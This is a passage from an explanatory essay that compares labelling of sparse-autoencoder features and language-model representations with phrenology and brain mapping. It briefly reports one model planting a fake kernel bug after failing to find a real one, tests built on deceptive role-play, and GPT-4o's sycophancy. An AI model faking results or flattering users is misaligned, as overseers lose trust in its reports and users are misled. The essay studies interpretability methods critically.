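Each measure has its own weights a₁, a₂ and so on, and each person has their own values of the factors F₁, F₂ and so on. The team grouped measures with similar weights into clusters.

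| | Surveys | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Variables taken from them | 64 | 129 |
| Factors | 12 | 5 |
| Clusters | 12 | 15 |
| Average share of the variation in real-life outcomes that the factors predicted | 10% | 1% |

The surveys and the tasks were almost unrelated, even where they were meant to measure the same thing, such as impulsivity. The outcomes in the last row included drinking, smoking, income and mental health. Different survey factors predicted different outcomes. Emotional control was enough to predict mental health, while binge drinking was associated with a mixture of attitudes to risk and reward. Eisenberg and colleagues concluded that self-regulation is not a coherent trait. It may be a name for many situations that have little in common except a conflict between a desire and a goal.

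When 150 of the participants repeated the tasks and surveys, individual tasks gave much less stable results than surveys, and unstable measures correlate poorly with other measures. But the task factors, which combine many measures, were stable and still predicted very little. The surveys may have predicted outcomes better partly because the outcomes were also self-reported. For example, people who drink heavily may describe themselves as impulsive because they drink.

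This is a real revision of a category, and phrenology had no equivalent. But the researchers' choices affected the new categories at several points. A factor for agreeableness appeared only because the surveys included a standard personality questionnaire. The time people took to stop a movement fell under the same factor as their general speed of perceiving and responding. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that they would probably have found a separate factor for stopping, and called it "response inhibition", if they had not included the measures of general speed.

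The choice of axes matters as well. For any two factors F and G,

aF + bG = ½(a + b)(F + G) + ½(a − b)(F − G),

so an analyst can replace F and G with their sum and their difference and fit the data exactly as well. If F is speed and G is caution, someone else might report two factors that are mixtures of both and give them other names. Researchers settle on one version by a rule that makes the factors easy to interpret, as Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge. They had also planned a different kind of analysis, and changed to factor analysis partly because psychologists know it well. They left four of the task clusters unnamed because the contents were too ambiguous. Those clusters may be noise, or they may be categories for which psychology has no word yet.

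### Domains from 18,155 papers

Beam, Potts and colleagues (2021) used data on brain activity as well as text in *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology*. They collected 18,155 papers that reported the coordinates of brain activity, about 605,000 points in all, and assigned each point to one or more of 118 brain structures. They also searched the papers for 1,683 terms for mental functions and tasks. They then derived their categories, which they call domains, in five steps.

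1. Count how often each term and each structure occur in the same paper, using 70% of the papers.
2. Measure how far each pair exceeds chance, as log [P(t, s) / (P(t) P(s))], where P(t, s) is the share of papers with both the term t and the structure s.
3. Sort the structures into k groups, so that structures with similar links to the terms fall into the same group.
4. Give each group the terms that go with it most consistently, from 5 to 25 of them, and keep the number that predicts best in papers not yet used.
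5. Name the group after whichever of its terms has the most connections to the others.

With k = 6, the domains were named memory, reward, cognition, vision, manipulation and language. Unexpectedly, the memory domain included emotion, and the cognition domain combined emotion with cognitive control. With eight domains, emotion separated from memory, and with 22, recalling and encoding had separate domains. The team said that no number of domains was the right one, and chose six partly because it made the domains easier to interpret.

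Beam's team compared its six domains with two lists written by committees of experts: the Research Domain Criteria, a framework from the US National Institute of Mental Health, and the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, psychiatry's standard list of disorders. In papers the team had set aside, the new domains linked terms and brain activity better than either list. The comparison somewhat favored the new domains, because the team had chosen their terms for their ability to predict, while the committees had not written their lists with that test in mind.

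Much of the data consisted of words that researchers had written, although Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, presented the project as a way to find out what would happen if the data could "speak for itself". The 1,683 terms came from existing lists, including the Cognitive Atlas and the Research Domain Criteria themselves. A paper's vocabulary depends on what its authors expected to find, and Beam and colleagues expect that this bias affected their results. A computer named the categories, but it could choose only from the same terms. So although the method could put "emotion" and "memory" together, it could not discover a category that psychologists had never put into words.

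The brain data did, however, move the categories away from the ones psychologists already had, as a sceptic about those categories would hope. When Beam's team derived the domains from the words alone, the result was more like both of the older lists.

The third step also placed every structure in exactly one group, so the analysis could not have found the reuse that Anderson described. Beam and colleagues concede that some regions, such as the insula, are active across a wide range of tasks. Quah, Jo and colleagues allow for this in a later study, *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*. They analysed 84 maps of brain activity from 6,192 people with a model in which one factor stands for activity common to all tasks and others for particular domains. This model fitted the maps better than the Research Domain Criteria did.

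### Features before names

A sparse autoencoder seems to escape these problems, because its training involves no list of mental categories or terms. A feature can turn out to be active on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge without anyone having looked for one. Gall, by contrast, had decided that there was an organ of murder before he looked for it in new skulls, and Beam needed a vocabulary before counting anything. This is the best reply that interpretability researchers have to the charge of phrenology, and it is largely right about how they find features, although the method itself favours some features over others.

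Training penalises a dictionary for the total strength of the items in use. Suppose a model represents a text's language and subject with two directions, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The activity for a French legal text is then the sum of the "French" and "law" directions. A dictionary with a separate item for each direction can rebuild this activity exactly by using both items at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a single item for French legal texts, pointing halfway between the two directions, can also rebuild it exactly by using that item at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.4λ. Four languages and five subjects require nine separate items or twenty combined ones. If the dictionary has room for all twenty, training therefore favours the combined items, although the model in this example represents language and subject separately.

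The size of the dictionary matters, much as the number of groups did for Beam. In Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton's team found that a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Things rarely mentioned in text were also generally less likely to have a feature. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

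A dictionary feature is also a single direction by definition, but models may represent some things in other ways. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A dictionary might divide the circle into features for Monday, Tuesday and so on. Even if all seven labels were accurate, a person reading them would not learn that the model arranges the days in a circle.

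This doesn't make features arbitrary, because researchers can vary the penalty, the size and the text, and see which features still appear. But deriving features from the data answers only part of the charge of phrenology, which is also about how parts get their names. The labeller picks a familiar phrase, as Spurzheim did. This hardly matters for a bridge, since everyone agrees on what a bridge is. But a labeller who chooses "deception" or "evaluation" brings in a whole theory of mind, even though the autoencoder found the feature without using that theory.

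### Codes in place of names

The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized such words in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). Programmers at the time often named parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL, and he called these names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott advised programmers to call it G0034 instead, and then see whether they could convince themselves or anyone else that G0034 does some part of understanding. He also thought that the General Problem Solver, a famous program of the 1950s, would have caused less needless excitement if it had been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

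Dictionary features already have serial numbers, so anyone can apply McDermott's test to a paper about them. The statements in this table are invented.

| With the label | With a code | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing the deception feature cut false answers from 30% to 10%. | Suppressing feature 4,071 cut false answers from 30% to 10%. | Everything |
| The deception feature was active, so the model was probably lying. | Feature 4,071 was active, so the model was probably lying. | A conclusion that needs separate evidence |
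| The model has a deception feature, so it is capable of deceiving. | The model has feature 4,071, so it is capable of deceiving. | Nothing |

The test identifies arguments that depend on the label. It can't show that the label is wrong, because replacing labels with numbers removes good labels too. If earlier experiments had shown that feature 4,071 is active almost only when the model is lying, the second statement would be reasonable, and a reader could check those experiments.

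Codes are a poor substitute for names in everyday use. In 1909, Korbinian Brodmann numbered areas of the cortex, which he distinguished by the arrangement of their cells. His numbers are still useful for saying where something happened without saying what it means. But students have to learn that area 17 receives signals from the eyes, and once they have, they make the same assumptions about "area 17" as about "visual cortex". Nobody could learn more than a tiny fraction of the numbers for 34 million features.

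### New words

A new word might avoid the old assumptions and still be easier to use than a number. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and models divide the world differently, so no existing word is likely to fit a model's concept exactly. Its example is a unit that researchers at OpenAI found in 2017 and called the "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a review was positive. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would write the concept as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", to remind readers that it probably differs from ordinary sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

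One objection to coining new words is that a long enough description in ordinary English would do just as well. Proponents reply that people need words to be short so they can combine them, as English speakers made "houseboat" and "courthouse" from "house". This is a good argument for a short word, but less clearly for a new one. If the new word is an ordinary one like "sentiment" with a letter attached, readers may also drop the letter.

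Their more original proposal is to teach the word to the model. They add a new token to the model's vocabulary, write it into prompts, and train only the list of numbers that represents it. Everything else stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) traces the idea to the early 1990s, when researchers added a node for a new concept to a neural network and trained only that node.

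In one trial, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim wanted a word for answers that the model Gemma itself would score highly. They had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them, and trained the word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for an answer that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5, against 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. When they asked for a "good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one, and when they asked for a "not good" one, it refused to give a recipe. The new word let them produce examples of the concept on demand, but they still needed words such as "effusive" to tell anyone else what it meant.

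*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which the team taught a small version of Gemma new words for seven kinds of answer, including short, flattering and wrong ones. On average, using a word moved Gemma's answers 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the training examples. The team then had Gemma describe each word, put the description into a prompt in place of the word, and measured the effect. Longer descriptions, which a stronger model had summarised from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, moved the answers 83% of the way on average.

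Single-word synonyms did worse, and some were strange. For a word that meant "in one sentence", Gemma gave "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened answers from Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms" because they affect models in a way no human speaker would expect.

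Other synonyms suggest a simpler explanation. Training each new word had to start from the numbers for an existing word, and the team chose "accurate" or "single" as neutral starting points.

| What the team taught | Starting word | Synonyms that Gemma gave | Largest effect of any of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | accurate | exact, precise, accurate, identical | 57% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated, single | 5% |
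| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon, unique | 25% |

Most of these are ordinary synonyms of the starting word rather than of the meaning the team had taught. Asking for an "accurate" answer, without any new word, already moved Gemma 27% of the way to short answers. So a new word may keep much of the starting word's meaning, and a person who asks the model to define the new word may get that earlier meaning.

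Richer teaching might reduce this. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, started from the word "thing" and trained each new word on about a thousand pairs of answers to the same request, one with an undesirable trait such as recklessness and one without. The model had to say which answer showed more of the trait, and which change would remove it. Because both answers were about the same subject, the word was more likely to pick up the trait than the subject. But someone still had to decide which answers were reckless, so the new word named an existing category. The same is true of most words in the earlier experiments, except those that researchers based on a model's own scores or probabilities.

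People also have to work to learn a truly foreign concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim cite a study by Lisa Schut and colleagues, who extracted chess concepts unknown to human players from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four of the world's best grandmasters. The grandmasters learned from positions and the moves AlphaZero chose in them, because a name alone would have been useless. Readers of a paper about a feature with an unfamiliar name would similarly need to see passages on which it is active, similar passages on which it is inactive, and what the model does when someone changes it. That effort makes sense for the few features on which an important claim depends. People will go on using rough English labels for the millions of others, which does little harm as long as nobody draws conclusions from the words.

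## Where dictionary features differ from faculties and brain regions

The history of naming mental faculties and brain regions is a warning about feature labels only if the labels are similar enough to the old names that the same mistakes are likely. The two cases differ in four main ways, only some of which are reassuring. Most feature labels describe a subject rather than a mental power, language models learned from human writing, researchers can repeat any experiment on a model exactly, and a feature is not a fixed part of the model.

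### Labels for subjects and names for powers

Gall's theory of an organ of murder was wrong about why people kill. Labeling a feature "bridges" when it is active only on the Golden Gate Bridge is a smaller mistake, about which texts activate the feature. Better examples will correct the label without requiring anyone to revise their view of what the model is disposed to do.

The faculty mistake comes back when someone reads a content label as the name of a capacity, a motive or a state. Suppose that a feature's top-activating examples are letters of complaint, quarrels in novels and reports of riots, and that its label is "anger". The label might mean that the text concerns anger. It might also mean that the model is angry, or at least in a condition that does for the model what anger does for a person, such as lasting for a while and spilling over into unrelated tasks. The two readings predict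 different results:

| Situation | If the feature means "text about anger" | If it means that the model is angry |
|---|---|---|
| The model calmly summarises the *Iliad*, which begins with the anger of Achilles | Active | Inactive |
| A user deletes the model's work for the third time, without comment | Inactive | Active |
| The conversation then turns to a spreadsheet | Inactive | Still active |
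| A researcher raises the feature while the model works on the spreadsheet | The model brings up anger | The model becomes careless or unhelpful |

If a steered model writes furious prose, that doesn't show which reading is right, because a writer who isn't angry can write it too. The feature might also represent the user's anger, in which case raising its activation could make the model more apologetic.

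Published work sometimes infers a state from content in this way. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read the activity of Anthropic's models with what they call a Jacobian lens. The lens gives each token in a model's vocabulary a direction in the activity that, averaged over many contexts, makes the model more likely to write that token later. In one session, Claude Opus 4.6 searched some code for a kernel bug, failed to find one, and decided to plant a fake. "Panic" appeared in the lens at that moment, and Gurnee's team counts it among the model's "emotional reactions". The timing fits that reading, but the word may have been about software, since the task involved a kernel and programmers call a fatal crash of an operating system's kernel a "kernel panic". Someone could repeat the session with a different kind of bug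 and see whether the word still appears.

Even when a model applies a concept to its own situation, it may not be in the state the concept describes. Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper, and Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, collects their replies. In one, Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, point out that thinking that something is bad does not itself feel bad. A model could represent its own situation as infuriating and use that in its reasoning without being in a state anything like human anger.

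Because of this difference, the precedent of phrenology's faculties does not apply to most labels, but it does apply to "panic", and to "anger" once someone uses it to describe the model.

### Categories learned from human writing

Evolution did not require the brain's parts to correspond to English nouns. People used words such as "memory" and "courage" to describe one another's behaviour, and it would have been luck if each word had matched a piece of tissue. Language models, by contrast, learn by predicting what people write, and people write in these terms. A model that tracks whether a character is angry can better predict whether he closes the door or slams it. The model may therefore use everyday categories as variables, which gives a labeller who picks a familiar word a better chance of being right than Gall had.

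Some of the best evidence for this comes from an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and, while it processed a question about the passage, swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", leaving the rest of the activity unchanged. The model then answered that the passage was in French. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when they asked for the currency before the euro, it answered the franc instead of the peseta. "Spanish" is evidently the right name for something the model uses to answer various questions.

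However, when the team prompted the altered model to continue the passage, it continued in fluent Spanish. It also still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The results were similar for eight passages. Whatever keeps the model writing in Spanish is apparently separate from the direction that goes with the word "Spanish".

The team found something similar with grammar. One passage stopped where the next word had to be an adjective, and the model correctly supplied "unacceptable", although "adjective" was not among the lens's top words anywhere in the passage. "Adjective" did appear when the team asked the model which part of speech would come next. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right width with no numbers in the lens, but numbers appeared when it was asked how many characters a line contained.

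These results support an objection to the argument from human writing. A model has to represent a category to predict what people write about it, but its workings need not be organised by that category. A model trained on enough Victorian books can predict what phrenologists wrote, so it may well have features for destructiveness and acquisitiveness. Those labels would correctly describe what the features represent, but they would not show that destructiveness is one of the model's own faculties.

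The objection also strengthens one part of the warning. Finding a brain region that matched a category was already poor evidence for the category. Finding a matching feature in a language model is even weaker evidence of how the model works, because almost any category that people often write about is likely to have one.

Training can give an everyday category more influence over a model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues cut off transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 at work partway, added a request to reflect, and trained the model to answer with a reflection based on ethical principles. They then tested it in situations where nobody asked it to reflect. In one test, the model had to report on a search for software bugs in which an AI agent had planted a fake one. The model's average dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

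Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" had become more prominent in the lens. When the team removed the directions for 176 such words, dishonesty rose again to 0.22. Removing them from the original model made no difference. In a second test, which used role-play scenarios with secret instructions to deceive the user, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement.

The team picked the 176 words partly for their connection with ethics, and another language model graded the answers. Even so, this is much better evidence for a label such as "honesty" than top-activating examples would be, because the model's behaviour depended on the directions. It also suggests that a model's training can affect whether an everyday category describes its workings.

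### Tests that researchers can repeat exactly

A researcher can ablate a feature in a language model, restore the model, ablate another feature and run the same text again with nothing else changed. Broca could not do this with the brain of Leborgne, his patient who had lost his speech. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and he adds that biologists do not seem discouraged by their own task.

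Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are much less hopeful in their AI Frontiers commentary. They write that researchers often claim to have found the one role of a neuron or circuit, but people later find exceptions. Besides the BERT neurons whose themes changed with the dataset, they cite a 2023 study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. After months of work, the researchers identified a group of components that seemed to perform a particular task, but they did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect that models may not operate on a neat set of human-understandable concepts.

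This record is less damaging to the labels than it looks, because people found the exceptions by running the same components on new material. The BERT researchers exposed the misleading themes in the same study that described them, whereas about 145 years passed between Leborgne's death and the publication of the MRI scans of his brain. A field in which researchers find mistakes quickly is in a better position than phrenology, even if they make many.

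Hendrycks and Hiscott make a stronger argument about length. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that people can grasp might take up a paragraph. A paragraph has to leave out unusual cases, and those are often the ones in which a system becomes dangerous. This is mainly an objection to brief explanations of a whole model, and a label describes only one feature. But a label is also far shorter than a paragraph, and it leaves out unusual cases too. For example, the label "references to coffee" described most of what one feature responded to but omitted its responses to coffins.

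Quick tests also help only if someone runs them, and testing the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet at one feature per second would take more than a year. Researchers will test the labels they need to rely on, and so far there have been few of those. Potts is optimistic that interpretability will eventually make AI safer, but in 2025 he admitted that he had no success story to cite.

His example is the "extreme sycophancy" of OpenAI's GPT-4o. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and standing instructions. No analysis of particular components is publicly known to have helped. AI Frontiers also cites a test at Google DeepMind in which sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. If nobody uses a feature, a wrong label on it can last a long time, even if it would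 be easy to correct.

This difference still weakens the warning more than the others do, because it lets researchers correct labels in a way that phrenologists could not and brain scientists can only partly. But it applies fully only to a particular model and dictionary, and dictionaries vary a great deal.

### Two dictionaries for one model

Almost every human brain has an amygdala in roughly the same place, so a second laboratory can test a claim about it on other people. A dictionary feature may not reappear even when the same laboratory trains a second autoencoder on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The only difference was the random seed, which determines the weights that an autoencoder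 starts with. They compared the two dictionaries in three steps:

1. Pair each of the 32,768 features in one dictionary with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairs that make the average cosine similarity as high as possible.
2. Do this once with the encoder's weights wᵢ and once with the decoder's directions dᵢ.
3. Count a feature as shared if it has the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

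A similarity of 0.7 means an angle of about 46 degrees, a fairly lenient standard, though well above chance. Only 42% of the features met it. In a larger dictionary of about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% did. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35% of the features in any one of the nine had no match in the other eight.

A label can be accurate even if it describes a feature that another run would not have produced. A language model described one of the unmatched features as active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the description got a detection score of 0.87. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.1, and its description, about characters inside longer words, scored 0.56. By contrast, both dictionaries had a closely matching feature for adverbs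 of frequency such as "often".

Autoencoders had fewer features in common when their dictionaries were larger, and more when they were trained for longer. Those trained with a penalty on total feature strength, like the one used for Claude 3 Sonnet, shared more features than TopK autoencoders did. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and autoencoders trained with the penalty.

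Some of the agreement that other researchers had found between dictionaries for neighbouring layers may also be an artefact. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had started every autoencoder in its public collection for the Gemma 2 models from the same seed, and they think this probably explains part of the agreement.

Comparing dictionaries trained with different seeds can't prove whether a feature belongs to the model. If the penalty favours a single item for French legal texts over separate items for French and for law, it will do so in every run, so dictionaries can agree on an item because of the penalty. Dictionaries that disagree still describe the same activity in the same model, so a feature found in only one of them may still be real. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activity, but that researchers should not treat it as a complete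 list of the features a model uses.

Larger groups of features may be more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), as cited by Hu and colleagues, compared separately trained autoencoders and found that individual features could be unstable while the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. A subspace is the set of all mixtures of a few directions. Different sets of directions can produce the same subspace, just as surveyors can lay grids at different angles over the same field. A name for the whole group, such as "legal citations", might therefore still apply after training with a different seed, even when a name for one direction would not.

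Feature labels have a weaker basis than the names phrenologists used, because the features can differ from one dictionary to another. Gall was wrong about the function of the brain region behind the ears, but everyone he examined had that region. Someone who writes "the deception feature" implies that the model has one such part, although another dictionary trained on the same model might contain several deception features or none.

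### Features of the activity and features of the model

Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argued in 2025 that there is a more basic problem than the dependence on random seeds. A standard sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct one layer's activity without regard to how later layers use it. It may therefore find patterns that appear in the activity because they appear in the texts, even if the model doesn't use them. It may also divide the activity differently from how the model does in its calculations, as with the combined item for French legal texts.

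One reply is that labels for combined items would still show that the model represents both language and subject, and that a researcher could work out the effect of "French" from what all the French items do in later layers. Chughtai and Bushnaq's side answered that the same defence would work for the model's individual neurons. The neurons describe the activity perfectly, and anyone who knew enough about the later layers could use them to work out the model's variables, which the dictionary was supposed to find.

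The reply is good enough for content labels, but not for claims that the model uses an item to do something. If an item is active on French legal texts and on little else, "French legal texts" is an accurate label, whether or not the model calculates with that item. Hu and colleagues also distinguish information that a network represents from information that it uses. They cite studies in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and in which how easily a property could be read out of a model was a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depended on it.

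Some newer methods include later layers in the training, for instance by optimizing the autoencoder to preserve the model's final output. Chughtai and Bushnaq welcomed this approach but doubted that the existing versions solved all the problems.

### A global workspace in a language model

The Jacobian lens is one method that takes later layers into account, because it measures how a change in activity affects what the model goes on to write. If h is the activity at some layer and token, and h′ is the activity at the last layer for that token or a later one, the lens uses the average

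J = E[∂h′/∂h],

taken over many positions in a thousand texts. The model's own output weights then turn Jh into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each lens direction therefore comes with a name, the token that it promotes, and nobody has to read examples and think of a label. The drawback is that the lens has no single direction for a concept that takes two tokens to name, such as "prompt injection", although the team has tried to extend it to phrases.

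Gurnee and colleagues give the name "J-space" to the activity that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can produce together. They argue that it functions as a global workspace, a term from the theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In that theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work without our awareness, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, contrasts a plan about where to go shopping, which a person can describe and control, with the constant adjustment of posture, which goes unnoticed.

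"Global workspace" names a capacity and is borrowed from a theory of the human mind, so it deserves as much suspicion as any faculty. Unlike most faculties, it came with a list of properties that the team could test. The first five properties in this table concern what the J-space does, and the other three concern its structure. Most of the figures are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Property | Test | Result |
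|---|---|---|
| The model can report its contents | Ask the model to think of something, such as a sport, then exchange that concept for another | The new word reached the five likeliest answers in 59% of trials when the team exchanged the part of the concept inside the J-space, and in 5% when they exchanged the rest |
| Instructions can change them | Tell the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copies an unrelated sentence | "Orange" appeared in the lens; without such instructions, target words almost never did |
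| The model reasons with them | Exchange "spider" for "ant" when the question is how many legs the animal that spins webs has | The answer changed from 8 to 6; such exchanges worked in 70% of trials |
| Many operations can use them | Make the same exchange, such as China for France, in questions about capitals, languages and continents | The answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 with a stronger exchange |
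| Routine tasks do not need them | Remove the ten strongest lens directions at each token | Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero in the severest version; judging whether a text was positive or negative hardly suffered |
| They occupy a limited range of layers | Examine the lens at every depth | Meaningful words appeared from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model |
| Capacity is limited | Count the directions active at once | About 25, which explained less than 10% of the variance in activity |
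| The model broadcasts them | Measure how strongly the next layer amplifies each direction | Up to about ten times as strongly as random directions |

At normal strength, the exchanges meant to work for every operation failed more often than they succeeded, mostly where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. They worked well for countries but badly for number words. Gurnee's team suggests that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the workspace, or that the lens directions for number words may not match the ones the model uses.

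Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the brain version of the theory, offered some of the most useful criticism. They called the finding a landmark, though they have an interest in a result that extends their theory. They also objected that the first draft did not demonstrate "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the workspace in the brain. The team then gave the model artificial mixtures of two country names. In early layers, the activity varied smoothly with the proportions of the mixture, but from about the depth where the workspace begins, it settled close to one country or the other.

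This exchange took place in late May and early June 2026, and the paper, published on July 6, included the new experiment. Disputes about the function of a brain region have rarely progressed so quickly.

Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 items was a lot for a workspace, since people can usually hold three or four things in mind. Many of the 25 were related words. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the lens at once, and only one or two in any single layer. Another difference is that the brain keeps information in its workspace by sending signals around loops, while a language model passes activity through its layers in one direction for each token. The J-space also lacks neurons of its own, which the brain's workspace is supposed to have.

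Butlin and colleagues divide the paper's conclusion into three claims. The weakest is that models have a privileged set of representations that they can report and use in reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with common mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that this stream is a workspace of the kind the theory describes, which connects specialised modules. They find the evidence strong for the weakest claim and inconclusive for the claim that there is a single stream.

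Butlin and colleagues also raise a problem of selection. The lens picks out directions because they affect what the model writes, so it is less surprising that these directions have wide effects inside the model, and each might have them by a separate route. They would be more convinced by attention heads that carry nearly everything in the J-space accurately from one token to another. The team has identified heads that favour the J-space on average, but these might carry only parts of it.

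Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work, repeated the core experiments on the openly available model Qwen 3.6 27B. He was persuaded that models store intermediate results in what he calls a "cognitive space" or "working memory", and that the lens gives an approximate view of it. He expects the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but also to produce many false positives. He declined to give a strong opinion on whether the space resembles a global workspace.

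The commentators largely accept the experimental results but disagree about how much the name should imply. "Working memory" requires only that intermediate results remain available for later steps. "Global workspace", in its original sense, also requires separate modules that exchange information through the workspace, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of clearly separate modules. They kept the name and dropped that requirement, much as Spurzheim widened "murder" into "destructiveness". But they stated the change openly, so other researchers can test for separate modules.
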